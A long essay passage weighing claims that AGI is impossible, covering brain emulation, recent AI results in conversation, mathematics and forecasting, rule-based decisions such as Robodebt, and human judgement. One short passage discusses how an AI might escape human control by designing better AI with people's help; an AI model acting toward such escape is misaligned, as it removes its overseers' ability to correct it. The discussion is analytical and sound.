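In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to providing both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 76,000 neurons in a mouse that was watching videos, then cut the same piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices. The cutting took 12 days, with people watching the machine in shifts around the clock, and five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. So far, people have corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons.

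| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole body (1986) | 302 | about 5,000 |
| Female fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | about 500 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | over 166,000 | 125 million |
| Human brain (not mapped) | 86 billion | about 10<sup>14</sup> |

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Working at the same speed as before, the mouse project's five microscopes would need more than 700,000 years to photograph a human brain. The pictures would fill at least 2 zettabytes, a million times as much as the mouse pictures. Even at $100 per neuron, the map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons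 are larger and harder to trace than those of a baby fish.

More microscopes and better software would reduce these figures, as they have since 1986. Computing power is less of an obstacle, because researchers have already run networks of simplified neurons that approach the human brain in size. Those networks are not copies of anyone's brain, since nobody has the data to make one.

### What the map leaves out

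A connectome maps the wiring of a dead brain. It does not show which neuropeptides each cell releases, how synapses change as the animal learns, or how hormones and the rest of the body affect the neurons. If people could never find these things out, the claim that nobody can record evolution's design would be true even for animals whose wiring is completely known.

So far, the missing parts look discoverable. For example, the fly model failed to capture the role of a type of neuron called Usnea. Flies need Usnea to start feeding, but it made no difference in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, which their equations ignore. When they blocked a gene that fly cells need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silent. In the worm, biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor that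 responds to it. Learning is harder to study, but Januszewski and Jain describe work on the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome with other data to explain how one of its brain circuits learns.

Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments, which are best done on small animals because researchers can record both the activity and the wiring of the same individual. Researchers could then add details to a model or remove them, and see when its predictions fail. Zanichelli and colleagues have already released a preliminary dataset of activity and wiring from a zebrafish larva.

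This method may not work for people. Researchers can take years to slice and photograph dead tissue, but they have to record neurons while the brain is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will make it extremely hard to record every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to work out what its cells do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody can do this reliably yet, even for a worm. This is the best reason to doubt that people will ever emulate a human brain, but nobody has proved that the problem can't be solved.

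The claim that people cannot write down evolution's design is therefore already false for a fly's wiring. It is true for a complete working fly and for a human brain, but only because present methods can't do it. Few people have tried, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The leading AI companies have not built any of their language models from a map of a brain. A failure to copy the human brain would limit these systems only if human-level intelligence requires the design that evolution produced.

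## What machine performance shows about the impossibility claims

The abilities of today's language models are evidence about whether intelligence requires evolution's design. We can also use them to check several claims by opponents of AGI about what machines would not do.

A fair assessment of those opponents' claims has to include the exceptions they made. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine would master open conversation, but they expected useful programs for routine exchanges such as booking a haircut. Jaeger granted that algorithms already beat people at chess, scheduling and mathematical proofs with many steps. Van Rooij and colleagues limited their claim to machine learning and to "the next few decades or so".

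| Authors and year | Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Most people will quickly sense that they are talking to a machine | False for short typed chats |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | No machine can master human conversation in full generality | Weakened |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | No machine can rival the cognitive performance of a crow | Open |
| Jaeger, 2023 | Algorithms cannot compete with people on ill-defined problems | Weakened |
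| Jaeger, 2023 | Algorithms cannot create new representations of what they know | Depends on what counts as new |
| Jaeger, 2023 | Algorithms cannot have goals of their own | Performance cannot settle it |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Learning will not produce human-level cognition within decades | Weakened |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Systems that seem to have human cognition are decoys | Performance alone cannot settle it |

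### Conversation

Landgrebe and Smith meant conversation on any topic, with a person who makes no allowance for talking to a machine. They thought such conversation was too varied for any dataset to cover.

The chatbots of 2019 seemed to support this. They gave bland answers such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in a test that Landgrebe and Smith cite. The pair expected most people to sense quickly that something was wrong with any machine they talked to.

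In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, then said after five minutes which one was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1, another model given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time.

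GPT-4o, which had no persona, scored 21 per cent, slightly below the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. GPT-4o clearly converses better, so the test measures how human a program seems more than how well it converses.

Machines have done worse in harder tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for a person. The participants needed more than five minutes, which suggests that Jones and Bergen's limit helped the machines. But the program was GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation in English, and listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for real speakers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell human group discussions from generated ones. Participants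 were right 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

The prediction that most people would quickly notice they were talking to a machine is false for short typed chats. The broader claim about all conversation is harder to judge, because no test covers every conversation and no person is good at all of them. Still, Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that only a machine with AGI could manage social chat. They have since denied that chatbots hold real conversations, and they count ChatGPT as narrow AI because, in their view, it can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material.

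### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a good test of that view, because the training material contains no solution. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that some arrangements exceed the limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

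By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain class of algebraic formulas can always be reversed by formulas of the same kind. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

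In November OpenAI released a proof about multiplying two large tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The method students learn takes about *n*³ steps. The proof shows that the best possible method takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. If *n* is 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent. Many researchers had expected *n*², so the model did not simply repeat what experts believed.

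Lists of successes leave out failures, but OpenAI has also released results from a large batch of problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 resulting manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

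Not all of these problems were neglected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, during the wave of AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

Jaeger's prediction allowed for some of this, because a conjecture is a well-defined problem and he lists proofs with many steps among the things algorithms do well. The results count more heavily against his claim that algorithms cannot create new representations of what they know. Mathematicians often solve an old problem by finding a new way to describe it, so at least one of these proofs probably relies on a new description.

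Jaeger could answer that the new description was already implicit in the data, but by that standard human mathematicians create nothing new either.

It is also not always clear who had the idea behind a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Until the dispute is settled, the proof is weaker evidence of machine originality than the others.

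### Longer and less tidy work

The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best result was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports a best result of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and says the length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

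Van Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to human level. Van Rooij repeated the claim in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), saying that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close". METR's trend is hard to reconcile with that prediction, at least for software.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and that figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, but gives no comparable number for it.

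Forecasting tests AI in conditions closer to what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading. On the website Metaculus, people and programs estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcome is known. No training data can contain the answers. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

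Another comparison matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best programs on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

These results weaken Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot compete with people when information is ambiguous or misleading. They don't refute all of it, because he thinks the hard part is working out what the problem is, and people had already done that by writing the questions and deciding exactly what would count as an answer.

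*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives his view more support. For the paper, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

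Jaeger says algorithms lack the ability to pick out what matters. But two Claude models reached the level of a human contractor at analysing a data centre. The models did not meet Epoch AI's standard, but most adults wouldn't either, and nobody would conclude that those adults lack general intelligence.

The unevenness of machine performance is more informative than the failure. A person who could settle a famous conjecture could usually also say which findings in a report were important. A model can have one ability without the other, so an impressive result in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do other work.

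### Robots and crows

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers can match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for selection to refine these skills until they take no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow at it. So a proof may seem harder than tying a shoelace only because people are worse at proofs.

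Driving is one exception to the pattern. In *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death. Waymo's own staff made the comparison, and it covers only the places where the company operates.

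In 2025, robots' results in housework were far behind what models had achieved in mathematics, though robots have probably improved since. In April that year, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered, though not every time. Their training included about 400 hours of similar work in roughly 100 homes. Later that year, programs in the BEHAVIOR Challenge contest controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning team scored 26 per cent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

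University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports Landgrebe and Smith's boldest prediction, that nobody can engineer a machine that would rival a crow's cognitive performance. They are thinking of an animal's ability to master an unfamiliar situation at once, without rehearsal. If they meant overall ability to solve problems, the prediction would already be false, since machines can write software and prove theorems and crows cannot. A fair test would take a robot with no training on wires or buckets and give it the problem solved by Betty, a crow that bent a wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. No robot has shown anything like a crow's full range of such abilities.

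If, as Moravec's explanation suggests, selection needed a very long time to refine movement, engineers may need a great deal of practice data to reproduce it. The internet holds far less of that data than of text, though robots can collect more by working. A mechanical crow would then be expensive and slow to develop, which is a much weaker conclusion than Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility.

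### Whether good performance is intelligence

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that machines had already achieved general intelligence. In Johnson's summary, they describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels and considered this enough, because we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

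They also argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking. They answer the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do by saying that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their *Nature* reply that Marcus published, they say that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that a high score on a test may show only that a system suits the test. They give the example of pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether there were people in them. The pigeons could do this with new photographs, but that did not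 make them capable of flexible reasoning about anything else.

Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Two systems can therefore agree on most cases and still differ on the ones where mistakes are most likely.

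Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, which METR's results counter. They also wrote that some of the Erdős problems AI had solved were open mainly because few people had worked on them, which the list of much-discussed problems counters. The pigeon comparison is also less apt now that the same model can write software, forecast elections and prove theorems. Their complaint about reliability still holds, as Epoch AI's trial shows.

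Part of the dispute is about which tasks count. Daniel Story, a reader commenting under Daily Nous' report on the article, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call that requirement an anthropocentric bias. Their case that AGI has arrived is much stronger if controlling a body is not a cognitive task, because otherwise the state of robotics is good evidence against it.

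Either way, the answer gives little support to the claim that AGI is impossible. Marcus and his co-authors argue that AGI doesn't exist yet, and everything they say is compatible with someone building it next year.

### Claims that performance cannot test

Chen and colleagues complain of "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond what machines have achieved. This is unfair to Landgrebe and Smith, who kept the same core argument in their second edition, but it better fits the claim that AI systems are decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues expect errors in exponentially many situations, and any test covers only a tiny share of them, so if a system passes, they can say that the test missed the errors. Their claim therefore needs support from something other than test results, and the theorem behind it does not provide this because it is not about human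 behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy adds that any such proof would first need a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has supplied.

Other objections don't depend on errors. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commenter at Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies would answer well, but Maudlin says that only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10<sup>430</sup> strings of a hundred words, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

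Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but the size also implies that a real machine that keeps answering new questions well cannot be looking up all its answers. Maudlin thinks that to be intelligent, a machine must also produce its answers in a way sufficiently similar to ours, and he admits that nobody understands how we do it. If he is right, people would have to build a machine that works differently inside, but he gives no reason to think that they can't.

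The philosopher Tim Crane sets a stricter condition. As Arnold (2026) summarises it in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Crane, anything with a mind must be an organism with a point of view. Arnold adds that it is hard to see how a language model could have a single point of view when hundreds of thousands of people are using it at once. A company could deal with that difficulty by giving one copy of a model one user and a continuous memory, but the copy would still not be an organism, however well it performed.

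Jaeger similarly requires an intelligence to have goals of its own, which come from keeping itself alive. No score in mathematics or forecasting could refute either view, because neither is about scores. Both may be correct about what a mind is.

Arguments that real intelligence requires being alive support "beyond human capability" only in an unusual sense. No silversmith can make a new Georgian teapot, because a Georgian teapot has to come from the eighteenth or early nineteenth century. The silversmith's failure has nothing to do with skill, and a good copy pours tea just as well. If real intelligence requires being alive, engineers who use only computers will fail to make it for a similar reason. That would not show that there is any proof, forecast or repair their machines could never carry out.

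## Decisions by written rules

Governments, banks and colleges already let programs make decisions about people, and many of these programs only follow written rules. People can write good rules for some narrow subjects, as MYCIN showed, though Cyc's builders never managed it for common sense. For a narrow decision, the question is whether written rules would produce better decisions than a person would.

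Written rules are attractive because the same case always gets the same answer, anyone with access to the rules can inspect each step, and the person or office that adopted each rule can be made to defend it.

### An applicant with four scores

Suppose a college has 40 places on a nursing course. It ranks applicants by an entrance exam, school grades, a referee's rating and months of paid care work, and gives all four equal weight. The factors come in different units, so the college first works out how far each applicant is from the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). One applicant's result looks like this:

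| Factor | Applicant | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam (out of 100) | 68 | 60 | 8 | +1.0 |
| School grades (out of 4) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Referee's rating (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Paid care work (months) | 3 | 9 | 6 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | +0.5 |

The fortieth-best applicant has a total of 0.8, so this applicant misses a place. The table shows that her exam and reference put her well ahead, but her lack of care work took a full point off her total. Two more months of care work would have raised her total to 0.83 and given her a place.

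Any clerk applying the written rules to the same file would reach the same answer. An applicant who spent a year looking after her grandmother without pay can object that the college counts only paid work, and whoever chose that rule has to defend it. A committee that turned her down after a short discussion might not be able to say what would have changed its mind.

However, the formula treats two applicants as "the same case" whenever their four numbers match, no matter how much they differ in other ways. It also relies on human judgement, since the referee gave the 4.5 without following a rule.

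### How simple rules compare with experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people: the clinical method, in which an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, and the statistical method, in which a formula combines the information. The book covered about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

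*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally good, but formulas are usually much cheaper.

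Many of these formulas had weights fitted statistically to past cases, which makes them very small trained systems. Better evidence for written rules comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), where the psychologist Dawes studied how formulas perform when nobody fits the weights.

One of his examples involved 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The formula gave equal weight to a student's test score, earlier grades and how selective their previous college was. Its results had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was only 0.19, although that figure comes from 23 of the students. Weights fitted to half the students and tested on the others did worse than equal weights.

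In another study, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better.

None of these formulas has anything like general intelligence, and none is very accurate. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in the teachers' ratings (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Dawes thought people overestimate how predictable a student's future is, and so reject a weak formula in favour of even less accurate human judgement.

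### Why adding up works

According to Dawes, this happens because experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did. The formula still depended on the doctors to identify those features.

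Experts are also inconsistent. They may judge the same file differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, whereas a formula gives the same result each time. When researchers built formulas to imitate individual experts, the formulas usually predicted outcomes better than the experts did.

The exact weights matter surprisingly little. Take two unrelated factors, *X* and *Y*, each with a standard deviation of 1. One office ranks people by *X* + 2*Y* and another by 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree completely about which factor matters more. The correlation between their totals is

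(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = 0.8.

The two offices agree even more closely if the factors tend to rise together, as test scores and grades often do. An office can therefore get most of the benefit without knowing the right weights if it has chosen good factors and knows whether more of each is better or worse.

In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. A written rule helped settle the argument by separating what the city wanted from what each bullet did. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted the points equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the old one and less likely to cause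 serious injury, and the city adopted it.

### The broken leg

Simple addition does not suit every decision. Both a high and a low body temperature are bad signs, so a formula that treats higher numbers as better will go wrong unless someone first converts the temperature into its distance from normal. And no exam mark should make up for an applicant's conviction for abusing patients. The college needs a separate rule to reject such applicants, which it can easily write once somebody has thought of it.

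In Meehl's best-known example, a formula uses a man's habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the records of his cinema visits, and whoever wrote the formula could not have listed every such event, which is the qualification problem again.

Letting an expert overrule the formula can correct some of its mistakes, but in a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust warned that experts see too many exceptions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 800 right. An expert correctly reverses ten forecasts for reasons as clear as a broken leg, but also reverses 40 others on a hunch. If the formula was right about 32 of those 40, the expert corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 32 new ones, which leaves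 786 correct forecasts. Had the expert reversed only the ten clear cases, 810 would have been correct.

Dawes also had an answer for people who find it unfair to be judged by numbers. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her without an interview and couldn't possibly know what she was like. He agreed that it couldn't, but thought an interview would not have shown this either. He considered it unethical to use a less accurate method because it feels more humane. His reply is strong if the interview's only purpose is to improve the forecast. But an applicant may also want to mention something the form did not ask about, and the formula gives her no way to do so.

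### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in social security payments. The amount people were entitled to depended on their income in each fortnight, which they had to report as they went along. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid them over a longer period. The judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the system used those records:

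1. It divided the income in the tax record evenly among the fortnights.
2. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the figures suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income.
4. If the person did not explain the difference by the deadline, it assumed that the averages were correct, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference.

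A hypothetical casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. For the next 13 she gets no shifts, truthfully reports an income of zero, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

The tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so the system counts $1,000 of income in every fortnight when she reported nothing. An income of $1,000 would have reduced her benefit by $450, to $100. She owes nothing, but the system bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850.

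Such cases were easy to foresee because many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, since the tax year and academic year do not coincide. People could prevent the error by sending in payslips or bank statements, but the government sometimes asked about wages from several years earlier, and many people struggled to find the documents.

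Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The government continued the practice even though about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. It conceded a test case in November 2019.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's main finding, that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026, Judge Beach approved a settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million that the government had already paid under an earlier one (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). He noted many documented cases of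 people whose deaths were connected to Robodebt. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

### Whether the code or the rule was at fault

The program's arithmetic was correct. A clerk applying the same rule with a pocket calculator would have demanded the same $5,850. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, and one of its phases was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the Australian system for deducting tax from wages).

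Officials also had reason to doubt the rule before the scheme began. According to passages of the inquiry's report that Beach quotes, government lawyers warned in late 2014 that the law required using actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed as before.

A different written rule would have avoided the false debts. The program could have used the tax records to decide whose payments to check, and demanded money only when payslips or other evidence showed what the person had earned in each fortnight. That rule would have been just as easy to code, but it would have taken more staff time and probably recovered less money.

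The main fault was in the rule, but automation made it much more harmful. An official examining each case might have noticed that a student earned all her wages in the holidays, and would have handled far fewer cases a day. The program could send out demands on a huge scale, leaving the people who received them to find the mistake.

Robodebt had the consistency that written rules are meant to provide, so it kept making the same mistake. It was also easy to inspect for anyone who knew the rule. Tribunal members could see what was wrong without knowing how to program, but the government neither changed the rule nor appealed to a court to settle whether it was lawful. Holding anyone responsible took much longer, and the claim that senior officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law was settled in 2026 without a trial.

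The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated decisions work and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also called for a clear way for people to seek a review and a body with the power to audit automated systems. Readable rules are of little use unless people outside the department are allowed to read them and can get mistakes corrected.

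### What European law counts as AI

Robodebt would probably not count as artificial intelligence under the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. That exception seems to cover dividing $26,000 by 26 and comparing the answer with a reported figure, as well as adding up the nursing applicant's four scores.

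The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as sorting records or doing calculations in a spreadsheet, and some very simple statistical predictions, such as forecasting with the average of past values. But they include systems that reason from knowledge that experts encoded, and give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. MYCIN would therefore count as AI even though people wrote all its rules, because its engine combined them to reach new conclusions.

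The legal boundary does not exactly match the distinction between written rules and training. It is also unclear how much a system must chain rules together before its calculation counts as inference. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the definition of an AI system.

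The definition matters because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Makers and users of these systems must, among other things, test them, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties would probably apply to a trained system that estimated people's fortnightly incomes, but probably not to a program that divided annual income by 26, even if it did more harm. EU data protection law partly fills this gap, since its restrictions on fully automated decisions with serious effects apply to both kinds of program.

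## Decisions by trained systems and the case for human judgement

If machines cannot have judgement, then computers are tools that never really decide anything, and the people who build or use them answer for the results. The main opponents of AGI accept roughly this conclusion. Jaeger holds that an algorithm acts on behalf of some person or organisation, "or it does not act at all." He would drop the term "AI agent" because it suggests software that acts for itself, and he wants public debate to focus on the dangers and opportunities of the narrow systems that already exist.

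Landgrebe and Smith also apply their mathematical argument to morality. In their view, moral behaviour comes from the same complex system as conversation, so nobody can emulate it in software. Written moral rules would not solve this, because they would face the qualification problem, as the plumber's rules did. For example, a doctor who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise if a cyclist is bleeding in the road.

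They also conclude that no AI could be evil in itself or want to take over society. They argue that machines could become ever more intelligent and escape human control only if an AI designed a better AI, and that it would at first have to persuade people to help. In their view, only an AGI could do this, so if AGI is impossible, people need not fear an immortal machine dictator. But people already help build better AI with little persuasion, because companies pay them well. Robodebt also showed that a program can do harm without wanting anything.

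### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, also wanted to keep important decisions in human hands, but he did not think AI was necessarily impossible. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his 1976 book of that name, in which he distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation that people can program, whereas choosing requires judgement, which takes account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

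Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care, and a program gives it to the one with a 70 per cent chance of survival rather than the one with 60 per cent. Comparing those percentages is deciding, in Weizenbaum's sense. But somebody first had to choose to rank patients by chance of survival and not, for example, by the years of life each could gain, and the percentages don't settle that choice.

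*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum's warning from 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which would leave people no basis for challenging it. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that engineers could build a system to interview people who come to a psychiatric clinic and produce their profiles, complete with charts. But he doubted that anyone should hand this task to a machine.

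He gave two reasons for his doubts. According to Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he wrote that since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", which leaves open that someone will find a way. His second reason, if true, would apply however much computers improved. He wrote that even when they reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

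Weizenbaum's second reason needs an account of what makes a basis unacceptable. One possibility is that a judge who sends someone to prison should know what it is like to lose years of one's life. A defendant could reasonably want such a judge even if a program would pass the same sentence. However, this applies to rather few decisions. It does not apply to reading X-rays, for example, because hardly anyone minds whether the person who reads theirs has ever broken an arm.

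### A test in medicine

The argument that machines should not decide because they have no judgement needs a further premise. It could be that decisions made without judgement are less accurate, or that they are wrong for some other reason even when accurate. Researchers can test the claim about accuracy, and medical diagnosis is a good place to do it because there is usually a right answer.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the test used in the study. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or a program starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

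A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or program asks for. If the file does not contain a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another language model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis.

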